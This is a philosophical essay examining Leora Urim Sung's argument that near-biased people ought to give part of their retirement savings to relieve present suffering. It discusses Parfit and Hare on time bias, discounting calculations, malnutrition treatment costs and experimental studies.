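# Leora Urim Sung's "Time Bias and Altruism" and concern for future people

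## The paper and the time biases it starts from

Most people care more about how their life goes this year than about how it goes in forty years. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Leora Urim Sung (2023) argues that people with this attitude have a moral duty to give up some of their distant-future well-being to relieve strangers who are suffering now. For someone on a comfortable income, that mostly means putting less money into long-term savings and more into charities that fight extreme poverty.

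Sung works in normative and applied ethics and received her PhD from University College London in 2023. Her other papers include one on whether a rescuer must save the larger of two groups.

The argument combines a psychological claim, that people discount their own distant future by giving a benefit less weight the later it will come, with a moral claim, that there is a limit to how far anyone may put their own interests ahead of a stranger's. Suppose morality lets a person count their present well-being several times as heavily as a stranger's. If that person cares only a fraction as much about their life at seventy-five as about their life today, then a loss at seventy-five is a much weaker excuse for not helping than the same loss today. If they discount steeply enough, there is a date, called the crossover point, after which their own well-being matters less to them than the stranger's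 does now.

### Near bias

Near bias is caring more about what happens soon than about what happens later, merely because it is sooner. Sung calls it near-future bias, the philosopher Derek Parfit called it the bias towards the near, and economists usually call it time discounting. A near-biased person wants pleasures early and pains late, and will accept less pleasure or more pain overall to get that timing.

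Sung suspects that many people would choose a pleasant two-day skiing trip this year over a pleasant three-day trip in five years, all else being equal. If every day's skiing is equally good, someone who picks the shorter trip gives well-being in five years less than two-thirds the weight of well-being now. At a constant rate, that is a discount of at least about 8 per cent a year. Her example for pain is that people put off dental treatment even though the delay means more suffering in the long run. Both examples are illustrations rather than data, and five years is much shorter than the decades a thirty-year-old has until retirement.

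We can't safely project the 8 per cent over those decades, because the rate may not be constant. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, describes a discount that is steepest near the present and then levels off. He imagines having to take a plaster off his leg. Five minutes beforehand, he decides to rip it off, since a moment of agony seems better than a long discomfort. When the moment comes, he changes his mind and eases it off slowly. A discount of this shape does not in itself undermine Sung's argument, which depends on how far the weight of a person's well-being has dropped by the time they are old. Most of that drop could come in the first few years.

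Someone's choice of the earlier ski trip shows near bias only if they value it more merely because it is sooner. They might instead choose it because their knees may not last, or because they may not live five years. Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias*, a 2024 survey of the arguments, has a similar case in which dinner at a favourite restaurant tonight is worth more than a voucher for dinner there in a year, since by then the place may have shut or the diner's tastes may have changed. Hardly anyone disputes that these are good reasons, and a person moved only by them has no near bias. In the ski case, anyone who thinks the later trip has less than a two-thirds chance of happening should expect fewer than two days' skiing from it, so they would take the earlier trip even if they cared equally about every year of their life.

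Podgorski also sets aside the wish for a life that improves over time. Someone with that wish cares about the order of events, and so about the story their life makes, which is different from caring how far an event is from today.

Philosophers and economists use the term "pure time preference" for discounting later well-being only because it comes later, leaving aside uncertainty and changes in wealth. Changes in wealth matter because an extra hundred pounds usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so people who expect to be richer later can value later money less without valuing later well-being any less. In Sung's test, someone is offered an early good and a late good, and is certain that the late one will be worth just as much to them when they get it. If they still want the early one, their preference is pure. She contrasts this with "mere" time preference, the ordinary preference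 for sooner goods when plenty can go wrong in the meantime.

Near bias, strictly defined, is a pure time preference about well-being. The working paper does not always keep to this definition. In one reply to critics, Sung defends discounting one's own future on the ground that the future is uncertain, which is a defence of mere rather than pure time preference.

Temporal neutrality, the opposite of a time bias, means giving equal weight to equal benefits and harms whenever they occur. A temporally neutral skier who was sure of both trips would wait five years for the three days.

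### Future bias

People also have a future bias, which means they prefer pains to be past and pleasures to be still to come, even at the cost of more pain or less pleasure overall. The usual illustration is a hospital case of Parfit's. In Sung's retelling, a patient needs a safe but extremely painful operation, which must be done without anaesthetic. The hospital gives patients a drug that makes them forget the operation as soon as it is over. The patient wakes up, and a nurse says that either the patient has already had a four-hour operation or a one-hour operation is still to come.

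Sung writes that most people would prefer to have had four hours of agony in the past than to have one hour still ahead, even though their life would then contain three more hours of agony. They would also prefer a shorter pleasure in the future to a longer one in the past.

Parfit's original case, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has a starker contrast, between ten hours of surgery yesterday and one hour later today. He explains that a drug removes the patient's memory of the surgery because memories of pain vary and some are themselves painful, whereas nobody has memories of a pain still to come. Once the memory is gone, the patient in either case believes that the pain happened or will happen and can roughly imagine it.

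Parfit expected some readers to distrust the amnesia, so he added a second case in which the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either it was five hours and the surgery is finished, or it was two hours and there is another hour to come today. Parfit would again hope for the first, although it means five hours of pain in total instead of three. A temporally neutral patient would hope for the smaller total in both cases.

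Future bias can hide near bias in people's behavior. Many people get unpleasant things over with early and save the best until last, which looks like the reverse of near bias. Parfit recalls deciding on his tenth birthday that from then on he would eat the marzipan last. He explains such choices by saying that people want their pains behind them and their pleasures still ahead, and that this wish can outweigh a near bias they also have.

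In his example, a patient can have a painful treatment now or wait a year for new equipment that will make it half as painful. Suppose the patient's near bias also halves their concern for anything a year away. The later treatment then troubles them only a quarter as much as treatment today. They may still choose treatment today, because waiting would bring a year of dread. The patient is still near-biased, even though the choice looks like patience or even a bias towards the distant.

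A person who saves for old age may still be near-biased, so the existence of savers does not refute Sung's psychological claim. But if near bias is compatible with almost any pattern of behaviour, it is harder to show that a given person has it, or how strongly.

Sung's argument depends mainly on near bias. A donor can give up a future holiday but not a past one, so feelings about the past don't affect the comparison. Future bias becomes relevant when Sung turns from self-regarding time bias, which is about one's own life, to other-regarding time bias, which a person holds on behalf of someone else. She models this part on an argument about past and future pain in Hare's (2008) *A puzzle about other-directed time-bias*. Using the case of a parent with a daughter in hospital, Hare argues that people cannot be too selective about when they are time-biased for others. Sung extends the idea to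 near bias. She reasons that if caring about someone means wanting their pain to be over, it should also mean minding their present pain more than pain they will feel many years from now. This is an argument by analogy, and a reader could accept it for past pain but reject it for pain in the distant future.

### From the working paper to the article in *Mind*

Sung's working paper won the 2022 paper prize of the Early Career Conference Programme at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. The institute had described the prize a year earlier as an award for the best paper by a programme participant. It issued Sung's paper in December 2023 as Working Paper No. 17-2023. The revised version, Sung (2025), *Time Bias and Altruism*, appeared in *Mind* in April 2025 (vol. 134, no. 534, pp. 373–396), though some lists date it 2024.

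The order of the argument changed between the two versions. In the working paper, Sung first says that people ought to have "a decent amount of concern" for others, then provisionally assumes that this amount is high enough, and the discount steep enough, to produce a crossover point. A critic can reply that decency requires much less concern. Sung later answers by appealing to a limit on permissible partiality, the extra weight that people may morally give their own interests over those of strangers. However large that extra weight is, she argues, it does not permit anyone to refuse to help a stranger in dire need when helping would require very little sacrifice.

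In the abstract of the *Mind* article, Sung now makes this limit a premise. She bases her conclusion on the two biases and "a plausible limit" on how far people may put their own present interests above the present interests of strangers. This is a better starting point because, although philosophers disagree widely about how much concern for strangers is decent, very few think that partiality towards oneself has no limit.

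In the abstract, Sung also claims that a similar conclusion holds even if people are near-biased only towards themselves, so readers can't avoid it just by rejecting other-regarding near bias. She adds that it holds whether or not near bias is rational. Both claims already appear in the working paper, in her replies to objections.

The practical advice is worded more softly in the later version. In the working paper, Sung writes that people ought to use their extra money to relieve present suffering instead of "saving up for a cushy retirement". The *Mind* abstract refers to "moral pressure" to donate money that would otherwise have gone into long-term savings. Such pressure is weaker than a settled duty because other considerations can outweigh it. But the abstract still uses "required" for the general conclusion that strangers' present interests come before one's own distant-future interests.

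### Two likely misreadings

Sung's argument in "Time Bias and Altruism" starts from the fact that people are time-biased. Most of the philosophical literature, which Podgorski surveys, is about whether time bias is rational. Sung has views on that question and spends several pages on it. She reports that most philosophers consider near bias irrational, but she thinks her argument holds even if they are right, because a person who cares less about their own old age still has to reconcile that attitude with how they treat strangers.

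Readers could also misread the phrase "distant future", especially in a paper from the Global Priorities Institute, which ran from 2018 to July 2025 and published a great deal on longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually reject giving any less weight to the well-being of later people. The magazine Nautilus recounts an example from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, in which a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will one day cut herself on the pieces, MacAskill thinks it makes no difference whether that happens in a week or in a century.

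The distant future in Sung's paper is only as far off as the giver's own old age, and the strangers who stand to benefit are alive and in need today. The working paper touches on longtermist questions only in two footnotes, and the institute lists the article under decision theory and ethics, separately from the papers on future generations.

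## The argument from near bias to a duty to give

Sung compares how much a person cares about their own well-being at some future date with how much they care about a stranger's well-being today. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People discount their own future.
2. Morality lets people care more about themselves than about strangers, but only up to a limit.
3. So if someone cares about strangers as much as morality requires, their own well-being loses ground to a stranger's present well-being the later it comes.
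4. If they discount steeply enough, there is a date after which they care more about the stranger's present well-being than about their own.
5. They therefore ought to give up well-being after that date if a stranger would gain at least as much now.

Sung illustrates this with a graph of concern against time. The lines for a person's own well-being and a stranger's both slope down, but the person's own line starts higher. The crossover point, Tn, is the date at which the person's own line has fallen to the height where the stranger's line began, so the person is indifferent between one more unit of well-being for themselves at Tn and one more unit for the stranger today.

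Only the starting height of the stranger's line matters here, because the stranger's future is not part of the comparison. Sung can therefore say that a similar conclusion holds for people who are near-biased only towards themselves.

A completely impartial person who discounted the future even slightly would value a benefit to a stranger now above the same benefit to themselves at any later time. Love can counteract this preference for the present, as when parents give up present well-being for a child's future.

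### When the lines cross

Sung gives no formula, and the one below is a reconstruction. Let $w$ be the most that morality allows a person's own present well-being to count, as a multiple of a stranger's. Let $r$ be the yearly rate at which the person discounts their own well-being. The crossover comes after $T$ years, where

$$\frac{w}{(1+r)^T} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \frac{\ln w}{\ln(1+r)}.$$

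| Permitted weight $w$ | $r$ = 2% | $r$ = 5% | $r$ = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 years | 22.5 years | 14 years |
| 10 | 116 years | 47 years | 30 years |
| 100 | 233 years | 94 years | 60 years |

With a weight of 10 and a 5 per cent discount, a thirty-year-old reaches the crossover at about 77. At 2 per cent, the crossover would come long after their death. None of these numbers comes from data, and philosophers have no agreed way of measuring $w$.

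The results also depend heavily on assuming a constant rate. *Time's Influence*, a review of research on time-related biases by Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2025), contrasts this "exponential" model with hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls with delay, as in Parfit's plaster example. Someone who is just indifferent between Sung's two ski trips gives well-being five years away two-thirds of its present weight. With $w$ = 10 and a constant rate, their crossover is 28 years away. If their discounting instead follows a standard hyperbolic curve, $1/(1+kT)$, the same ski choice implies a crossover 90 years away.

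There may be no crossover. Suppose a person's concern for their own future levels off at a fifth of their concern for their present. With $w$ = 10, even their most distant future counts twice as much as a stranger's present.

### When the lines never cross

Sung draws a second graph for this case, in which the stranger's line starts so low that the person's own line never falls to meet it. She marks two gaps on the graph. Distance *a* is the gap between concern for one's own present and concern for the stranger's present. Distance *b*, which is smaller, is the gap between concern for one's own distant future and concern for the stranger's present. In the example above, if concern for the stranger's present is 1, *a* is 9 and *b* is 1.

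The conclusion is correspondingly weaker. The person may refuse to give up a unit of their own well-being today unless a stranger gains more than ten units, but may refuse to give up a unit in the distant future only if the stranger gains two or less. They still need not trade one for one. The crossover is the point where this exchange rate reaches one to one. The rate can fall a lot without reaching that point. At a constant discount rate of 5 per cent a year, it falls from 10 to about 2.3 after 30 years.

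Sung uses her case of the stranger in dire need to answer the possible objection that we owe distant strangers very little, so that $w$ is enormous. The case puts some limit on $w$, and she argues that whatever this limit is for one's present, it is significantly lower for one's distant future.

I don't think this fully answers the critic, because the stranger in her example is "before me" and the people she wants us to help are far away. Someone who thinks physical nearness matters morally could accept the example and still set a much higher limit for people abroad. They would have to deny that there is any limit to escape the argument completely, but with a high enough $w$ they would have to give very little.

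### From "I care less" to "I ought"

So far, the argument mostly describes how much people care. Sung derives a duty from this by asking what a refusal to help would reveal.

If $w$ is again 10 and the discount 5 per cent, a person cares roughly 19 times as much about a unit of their own well-being today as about a unit sixty years away. If they refuse to give up the later unit for an equal benefit to a stranger now, they must care even less about the stranger's benefit. They therefore weigh their own present well-being more than 19 times as heavily as the stranger's, which exceeds the limit of 10. On Sung's account, the refusal is wrong because it shows less concern for strangers than morality requires.

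This works if the refusal reflects what the person cares about, but it may not. Someone could feel little for their seventy-five-year-old self and still save, because they think they have a duty to that self or because they promised their spouse they would. We could not infer much about their concern for strangers from their refusal.

Sung's argument depends mainly on whether the limit on partiality applies to people's concern about a loss or to the size of the loss. If it applies to their concern, a loss they hardly care about is a poor excuse for not helping, and the argument succeeds. If it applies to the size of the loss, near bias makes no difference, because a painful year at seventy-five is as bad for the person as an equally painful year now.

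Sung's argument has some merit. Missing a concert is a much worse excuse for refusing to drive an injured stranger to hospital if you didn't care about the concert. But people who don't care about a concert usually lose little by missing it, whereas the person who reaches seventy-five will mind the loss fully when it comes.

Sung's view also has the odd result that two people with the same income and prospects can have different duties. If one is temporally neutral and the other near-biased, the neutral one may keep savings that the other ought to give away. Sung partly accepts this when she considers the objection that near bias is irrational. She concludes that people should either stop being near-biased or sometimes sacrifice their distant future for strangers, and she suspects that most will find the bias very hard to give up.

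### Why giving usually comes out of savings

The argument has practical force only if donors to charity give up benefits in their distant future, not in their present. Sung argues for this with an example called Cinema. Someone is about to see a film, realises that the ticket money could do a lot of good, and gives it to famine relief. The next day they want to see the film again and face the same choice.

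Philosophers with very demanding views about charity think the person should give the money away every time. Most people disagree, so in real life a financially secure donor usually both gives to charity and sees the film, and the donation comes out of what they would have saved. One monthly donation makes no noticeable difference to their life now, but decades of donations leave them with a smaller pension.

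This seems plausible for people with money left over at the end of the month, though Sung offers no data on it. As she acknowledges, it doesn't describe people who cut back on coffee or cinema trips to give. It also doesn't describe people who have no savings. Sung thinks the amount people save for retirement should reflect their near bias, not that they should save nothing.

Her other reason for thinking that giving requires little sacrifice is that extra money does less for the rich than for the poor, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of wealth. They often model it by treating well-being as the logarithm of income. On that model, taking $100 from someone who lives on $50,000 a year lowers their well-being by $\ln(50{,}000/49{,}900)$, or about 0.002. Giving it to someone who lives on $1,000 a year raises theirs by $\ln(1{,}100/1{,}000)$, or about 0.095. The recipient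 gains about 48 times as much well-being as the donor loses.

That number makes near bias less important, but it doesn't weaken the duty to give. If $w$ is 10, a 48-fold gain is enough to require the donation, even out of the donor's present spending. Near bias changes the answer only for someone whose permitted weight is above 48. Leaving investment returns aside, a near bias of 5 per cent a year over 30 years would extend the duty to people with weights of up to about 206. Sung's argument therefore matters most to the readers she is trying to reach, who think they are permitted to favour themselves very heavily.

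### What $100 pays for

Sung says it costs $100 to save a child with severe acute malnutrition by giving them six to eight weeks of ready-to-use therapeutic food, a fortified peanut paste. She takes the figure from a 2022 UNICEF report.

The food alone now costs less than that. UNICEF's *FAST FACTS* (2026) says one carton is enough to treat one child, and UNICEF's *Ready-to-Use Therapeutic Food* (2025) says the average carton cost $46.70 in 2024. With international freight, a carton costs about $55, based on the estimates in UNICEF's *Humanitarian Nutrition Commodity Funding Update Q2 2026* (2026). That figure excludes delivery within the country and the cost of running a programme.

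In the cheaper programmes, $100 is about right for the whole treatment. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Taimaka* (2025), its account of its grants to a malnutrition programme in Nigeria, estimates $105 per severely malnourished child. Happier Lives Institute's *Treating acute malnutrition Taimaka* (2025) reports that Taimaka's own estimate for 2025 was about $87. Costs elsewhere can be far higher. Providers spent between $103 and $1,267 per child in ten studies of treatment that began in outpatient clinics, according to the systematic review *Costs and cost-effectiveness of treatment setting for children with wasting*.

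GiveWell expected a $4.79 million grant to treat about 45,000 children and avert 1,128 deaths, at about $4,200 per death averted. That is about one death averted for every forty children treated, mainly because most of these children would have survived the year without treatment. The estimate is very uncertain. GiveWell explains in *Community-Based Management of Acute Malnutrition (CMAM)* (2024) that it has to rely on observational studies from the 1980s and 1990s, because researchers widely consider it unethical to leave malnourished children untreated for a study.

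Sung also imagines a donor giving $1,200 over a year to provide food, medicine and treatment for one child. At Taimaka's costs, the same amount would treat about eleven children and have slightly more than a one in four chance of preventing a death.

Her argument still holds after this correction. If a saved child lives another sixty years, $100 buys well over a year of life on average, and it also helps children who would have survived anyway to recover. Sung compares the benefit to the children with what a well-off person gets from $100, which she suggests is a few more meals out or some Uber rides instead of the bus.

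### Loved ones and inheritance

Someone might accept all this about their own retirement and put the money in their child's savings account instead. People tend to see heavy spending on oneself as selfish and sacrifice for one's children as admirable, so it may be permissible to give a child's interests much more weight than one's own.

Sung agrees that parents have reason to sacrifice more for their own children than for strangers, but denies that this has no limit. She thinks it is admirable for parents to sacrifice their present well-being for a child's near future, but that we would call it overparenting if they did so to fund the child's pension. She makes an exception for a child who, because of a disability, will never be able to live independently. Otherwise, she doubts that parents should leave a large inheritance while strangers are suffering now.

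The pension example is persuasive partly because a child's pension is so far off. An inheritance may arrive much sooner and pay for a house or the grandchildren's education, which seems a lot less like overparenting.

Unlike the main argument, this reply also depends on other-regarding near bias. It assumes that parents discount their child's future as they discount their own. Suppose a parent may give their child's well-being thirty times the weight of a stranger's. At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, that weight falls to about 7 for well-being thirty years away, but it stays at 30 if the parent is temporally neutral about their child. If the child will be comfortably off, diminishing marginal utility may defeat the objection even without this bias, since a gain to a stranger that is 48 times as large outweighs the full weight of 30.

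### Compound returns and the optimal saver

Savings also grow. At a 5 per cent annual return after inflation, $100 becomes about $432 in 30 years, so a donor who gives away $100 today loses much more than that in retirement income.

Sung replies that extra wealth in old age does little for someone who will already be rich, and that helping poor people early brings returns of its own. She cites research suggesting that children who grow up free of malaria earn 50 per cent more a year as adults. For malnutrition treatment these returns look smaller: GiveWell attributes 17 per cent of the Taimaka programme's benefits to higher income in later life and the rest to lower mortality. (Investing the money in order to give more later is a separate possibility, and Sung allows that high enough returns could justify it.)

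Sung credits the philosopher Christian Tarsney with a harder version of the problem. Suppose someone already saves exactly the amount that is best given their discount rate. Another $100 of spending now must then be worth the same to them as another $100 of savings, since otherwise they would save less or more. So by their own judgment, they lose as much by donating from savings as by donating from this month's spending.

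Suppose, in the logarithmic model, that a person spends $50,000 a year now, will spend the same in retirement, discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and earns 5 per cent on savings. If they give away $100 of savings, they will have $432 less in thirty years. They care 4.32 times less about that loss than about an equal loss today, so the discount and the return cancel out, and giving away the $100 matters to them as much as spending $100 less today.

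An optimal saver may still have a duty to give, and in this example would have one if $w$ is below about 48. But the argument for that duty would not involve near bias. It would depend only on the limit to partiality and the difference in wealth between donor and recipient, as older arguments for giving to famine relief do.

If the same person were going to have $100,000 a year in retirement, the $432 would matter half as much, and donating would be half as great a sacrifice. With only $30,000 a year, donating would be about 1.7 times as great a sacrifice as cutting present spending. Sung's reply about compound returns therefore works best for people who will be richer in retirement than their own discounting would recommend. She needs the same assumption to answer Tarsney.

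### Do people save more than their discounting warrants?

Sung makes that assumption openly. She writes that people are not rational economic agents, and that many save or invest despite their near bias because of social expectations and pressures. By their own standards, they save too much. This would be harmless if it affected only them, but the money could have gone to strangers. In the working paper, she does not support the claim with data on saving.

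Psychological research gives some reason for doubt. Gülüm Taş and colleagues describe present bias, a strong preference for immediate rewards, as leading people to favour short-term gratification over long-term benefits. The philosophical paper *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* notes that people also commonly associate near bias with poor long-term financial outcomes. If that association is right, many of the people who discount the future most steeply will have little savings to give away.

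But this is not strong evidence against Sung, because people can save too little for a comfortable old age and still save more than their own discounting justifies. For example, someone may care almost nothing about being seventy-five but have an employer who puts 5 per cent of their pay into a pension by default. To test Sung's claim, we would need to know both how steeply people discount their own future well-being and how much they save.

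Unspent savings are also hard to interpret. A retiree who leaves most of their money untouched might have saved too much, but they might instead be worried about living to a hundred or want to leave something to their children.

Hyperbolic discounting makes it unclear what counts as saving "too much". A hyperbolic discounter may want to spend freely today and start saving next year, then feel the same way when next year comes. If they lock money into a pension to stop themselves spending it, they save too much given what they want on payday, but about the right amount given their earlier plan. Sung would need to say which of these preferences determines what the saver owes to strangers.

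Sung's explanation for over-saving also makes it harder to infer that people who refuse to give care too little about strangers. If people save because their parents and colleagues expect it, the size of their pension mostly reflects those expectations and is weak evidence of how they weigh themselves against strangers. The charge is more convincing against someone who knows how little the extra savings matter to them and what the money could do for a malnourished child, and still decides to keep it.

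## Whether near bias is rational and whether it extends to other people

Sung's reply about inheritance depends on other-regarding near bias, which she reaches by extending Hare's argument about future bias.

### Hare's daughter

Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter* retells the original case. Your daughter is spending the summer at a monastery in Japan. On 28 July you learn by letter that she needs her wisdom teeth out. Depending on which drugs were available, she either had a painful extraction on the 27th or will have an unpleasant but painless one on the 29th. Most people Hare asks hope for the painless one on the 29th. Now suppose the letter came sooner and you flew out, so that on the 28th you are at her bedside while she sleeps. In this case, most people hope that she had the painful extraction yesterday.

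People tend to think that both preferences are appropriate for a loving parent. Hare thinks they can't both be. Hare (2012), in *Time*, repeats his argument with a father who doesn't know which of two monasteries his daughter is in. He flies to one and her mother flies to the other. He finds someone asleep in the dark who may or may not be his daughter. He is better at calming her before an operation, and her mother is better at comforting her afterwards. His preferences are then as follows:

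- If she has had the more painful operation, he would rather she were far away, with her mother.
- If she is far away, he would rather she still had the less painful operation to come, because at a distance he wants her to have less pain in total.
- If she still has the less painful operation to come, he would rather she were near, with him.
- If she is near, he would rather she had already had the more painful operation.

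That brings him back to where he started, so his preferences are circular. If circular preferences are irrational, then to be rational, he must be future-biased for her in both places or in neither.

The circle doesn't settle which. In 2008 Hare chose future bias, because the daughter would almost certainly want the pain to be in the past, and it would be strange if caring about her meant wanting the opposite. On his website, he summarizes his answer as "Yes, in spite of prevalent intuitions to the contrary." In his later survey he writes only that "something has to give", and he knows of no persuasive argument for future bias even in one's own case. Sung relies on his earlier answer.

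### From past pain to distant pain

Sung extends Hare's argument to near bias because most people are near-biased about their own lives. She adds that anyone who has no preference between a person suffering now and suffering many years from now has failed to imagine that person's present condition.

Hare doesn't take this step. His survey mentions near bias once, in a note, to say that it "is a different thing".

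His consistency argument carries over. A father who was near-biased for his daughter at her bedside and neutral when she was far away could end up in the same kind of circle. But he could escape it by being neutral in both cases, so Sung still needs the claim that he should adopt his daughter's preferences. That claim is much less plausible for near bias. Hoping that her pain is already over does her no harm, since nobody can change the past, but near bias affects what people do. If a twenty-year-old wants to skip a filling now and risk something much worse at forty, a father who adopts her preference and acts on it may leave her with more pain, and at forty she will wish he had not acted on it.

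Sung considers the objection that parents shouldn't adopt a child's irrational preferences. She replies that this may be true only of parents, since doctors, out of respect for the patient, go along with medical choices they consider irrational. But a doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment without sharing the preference behind it, and usually still hopes the patient will change their mind.

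The appeal to imagination can also support the opposite conclusion, because a person's old age is as easy to neglect as their present. Caruso, Latham and Miller, in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, cite research by Hershfield, John and Reiff in which imagining the distant future led people to give retirement saving a higher priority. If concern for others requires vivid imagination, that concern may well make people less near-biased on their behalf.

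Another argument for Sung's conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the view that mere closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people. On this view, someone suffering now has a stronger claim to help even if they are temporally neutral about their own life. Lloyd concedes that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the view out of hand.

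Sung's main argument doesn't require near bias to extend to other people. But if it didn't, she would lose her reply about inheritance and her suggestion that donors should favour charities that relieve present suffering over charities whose benefits come much later, such as education charities.

### Experiments on past and future

Sung cites two experiments in support of Hare. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people to name fair pay for boring work that was either past or future. According to *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021), participants awarded themselves 60 per cent more for future work than for past work, but awarded other people the same amount for both.

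Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton (2021) asked about preferences directly. Participants imagined that they, or someone else, had recently eaten a favourite or most disliked meal or would soon eat it. The other person had a name, a job, and some likes and dislikes. A significant majority were future-biased both for themselves and for the other person. Greene and colleagues suggest that these details helped participants imagine being that person, whereas the people in the 2008 pay experiment were complete strangers. Sung reads this as support for Hare's view that neutrality about others comes from detachment.

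One experiment is about pay and the other about preferences, so they differ in more than the amount of detail. Caruso, Latham and Miller therefore tested the explanation directly, with 834 US participants recruited online. Each read about an implant that would cause one day of pain or pleasure in themselves, their best friend or a stranger, and said whether they would prefer that day to be two days in the past or two days in the future. Before answering, half spent about a minute imagining a related scene in detail and then described it in writing, while the other half did simple sums.

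Among those who had done sums, 52 per cent wanted their own day of pain to be in the past. The figure was 39 per cent for a best friend's pain and 38 per cent for a stranger's. These differences look like what Hare would predict, but no difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Imagining the stranger in detail didn't raise the figure, as only 23 per cent of that group wanted the stranger's pain to be past. Each group had fewer than 85 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

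Caruso, Latham and Miller also repeated the pay experiment with 856 people and found no premium for future work in any condition, including participants' own work. They report that a separate 2022 replication by Halabi and colleagues also failed. We can therefore conclude little from the neutrality towards strangers in the 2008 experiment, since the contrast with people's own case may not be real.

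Future bias also seems to depend on how researchers ask about it. When Greene and colleagues replaced an agree-or-disagree scale with a slider running from yesterday to tomorrow, most people preferred to have even their own disliked meal tomorrow. The researchers think this is because the slider made participants feel they were choosing, and because they might be able to do something about a bad meal still to come.

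All of this evidence is about future bias. None of these experiments compares a pain tomorrow with a pain decades away, which is the comparison Sung needs.

### Experiments on sooner and later

De Oliveira and Jacobson (2018), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, come closer. They recruited 220 people in pairs of friends at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Each person chose how to split tedious typing between that day and a session six weeks later, both for themselves and for either their friend or a stranger. Someone who put nothing off would type for an hour. Each minute put off added between half a minute and four minutes to the later session, depending on the exchange rate. One randomly chosen decision then took effect, so the choices had real consequences.

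People put off more work for others than for themselves. On average, they assigned strangers 2.8 fewer minutes of typing that day than they assigned themselves, and friends 1.3 fewer, though the result for friends was only marginally significant. De Oliveira and Jacobson think the people choosing meant well but wrongly believed that others were less patient than they were.

To test this, they ran the experiment again and showed each decider how patient the recipient claimed to be. The gap for friends disappeared. The gap for strangers was no longer statistically significant, but at 2.5 minutes it had barely shrunk. The change between the two experiments was not significant for either group. So the evidence that information corrects the mistake is weak, and it comes mostly from the results for friends.

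It's also doubtful that these participants were near-biased. In the first experiment, when each postponed minute meant exactly one minute of work later, they did about 40 of their 60 minutes straight away and assigned others nearly as much immediate work. Someone who cared less about later discomfort would have put off most of the work. The participants may have wanted to get an unpleasant task over with, or worried that they would be busier in six weeks.

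Most of the earlier studies that de Oliveira and Jacobson review, which mainly concern money, found instead that people chose more patiently for others than for themselves. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, used real tasks and found present bias, an extra weight on the immediate present, when people chose for themselves but not when they chose for others. People could still discount others' later well-being at a steady rate, and the delays in such experiments are much shorter than the decades Sung has in mind. Still, people don't seem to take on others' near bias as readily as she suggests. She could reply that they ought to, but then she would have to rely entirely on the argument about adopting preferences.

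### Is near bias irrational?

The most common objection to near bias is that it makes people's lives go worse. The near-biased skier gets two days on the slopes instead of three. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* describes a broader version of this argument, that near bias is impermissible because it is associated with impulsiveness and poor health. Parfit points out that even people who reject the theory that everyone should do what is best for themselves mostly agree that we have no reason to care less about something just because it happens later.

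The deeper objection is that near bias is arbitrary, since the date of a pain makes no difference to how much it hurts. Hare argues against future bias by comparing it to the wish of someone who stands in a row of soldiers, knows that one of them has toothache, and wants to be south of the pain. If being past or future is only a relation like being north or south, then wanting one's pain to be past looks just as odd. Someone who thinks that time really passes can answer that a past pain is over, but that doesn't help with near bias, because a pain next week and a pain in forty years are both still to come.

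Many philosophers accept future bias and reject near bias. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects near bias should be temporally neutral about the past as well.

One argument against future bias is that it can lead people to make choices that leave them worse off. Hare adapts an example from Tom Dougherty about a patient who dislikes risk. On Course A, the patient has ten minutes of pain on Tuesday and five on Thursday. On Course B, they have ten minutes on Thursday only. They don't know which course they are on, and by Wednesday a drug has removed any memory of Tuesday.

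On Monday, Course A is the worse prospect because it involves fifteen minutes of pain and Course B involves ten. So the patient accepts a deal that takes a minute off Thursday's pain if they are on A and adds two minutes if they are on B. By Wednesday, they no longer care about Tuesday's pain, and B looks worse, so they accept a deal that takes a minute off B and adds two to A. Whichever course they are on, the two deals together leave them with an extra minute of pain.

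Hare doesn't think this proves that future bias is irrational, because there was never a moment when the patient could have decided to refuse both deals. Caruso, Latham and Miller cite a 2023 study in which about a quarter of people were both future-biased and risk-averse, and did make this kind of mistake.

Near bias does not always involve such changes of mind. Someone who discounts at a constant rate ranks two future pains the same way while both are still ahead. Parfit's patient with the plaster changes his mind because his discount is steepest near the present. The main objections to a constant discount are therefore that it is arbitrary and that it leaves the person with less well-being.

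Podgorski discusses near bias and future bias separately in the 2024 survey, which is natural if they raise different problems. Philosophers often assume that different factors explain the two biases, which makes it easier to condemn one and excuse the other. In *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* (2023), Miller, Latham and Norton find that assumption unwarranted and so see reason to doubt the different verdicts. This could help Sung if it led people to excuse both biases, but Greene and Sullivan would reject both. Even if the two biases have the same psychological origin, only one might have a good justification.

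### Weakening psychological connections

Sung's best defence of near bias comes from Parfit's work on personal identity. People are connected to their later selves by memories, intentions and desires, and these connections usually weaken over long periods. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to care less about one's more distant future. Jeff McMahan similarly holds that the weaker these connections will be, the less it is reasonable to care about a future good of one's own.

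This argument defends something narrower than near bias, because the discount depends on how much a person will change, not on how much time passes. A student may have little in common with the pensioner they will become, while a settled fifty-five-year-old may change very little by seventy-five. On this view, the people with most reason to discount their retirement are often the young, who usually have the least to give.

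Psychological connections between a person's present and future selves would help Sung with a problem in her main argument, which is that a loss at seventy-five is just as large however little the person cares about it now. If people may favour themselves because of these connections, they have less permission to favour a future self to whom they are less connected. Near bias alone doesn't reduce that permission. The drawback is that if the seventy-five-year-old is partly like another person, someone who gives away their pension is partly making another person pay for the gift.

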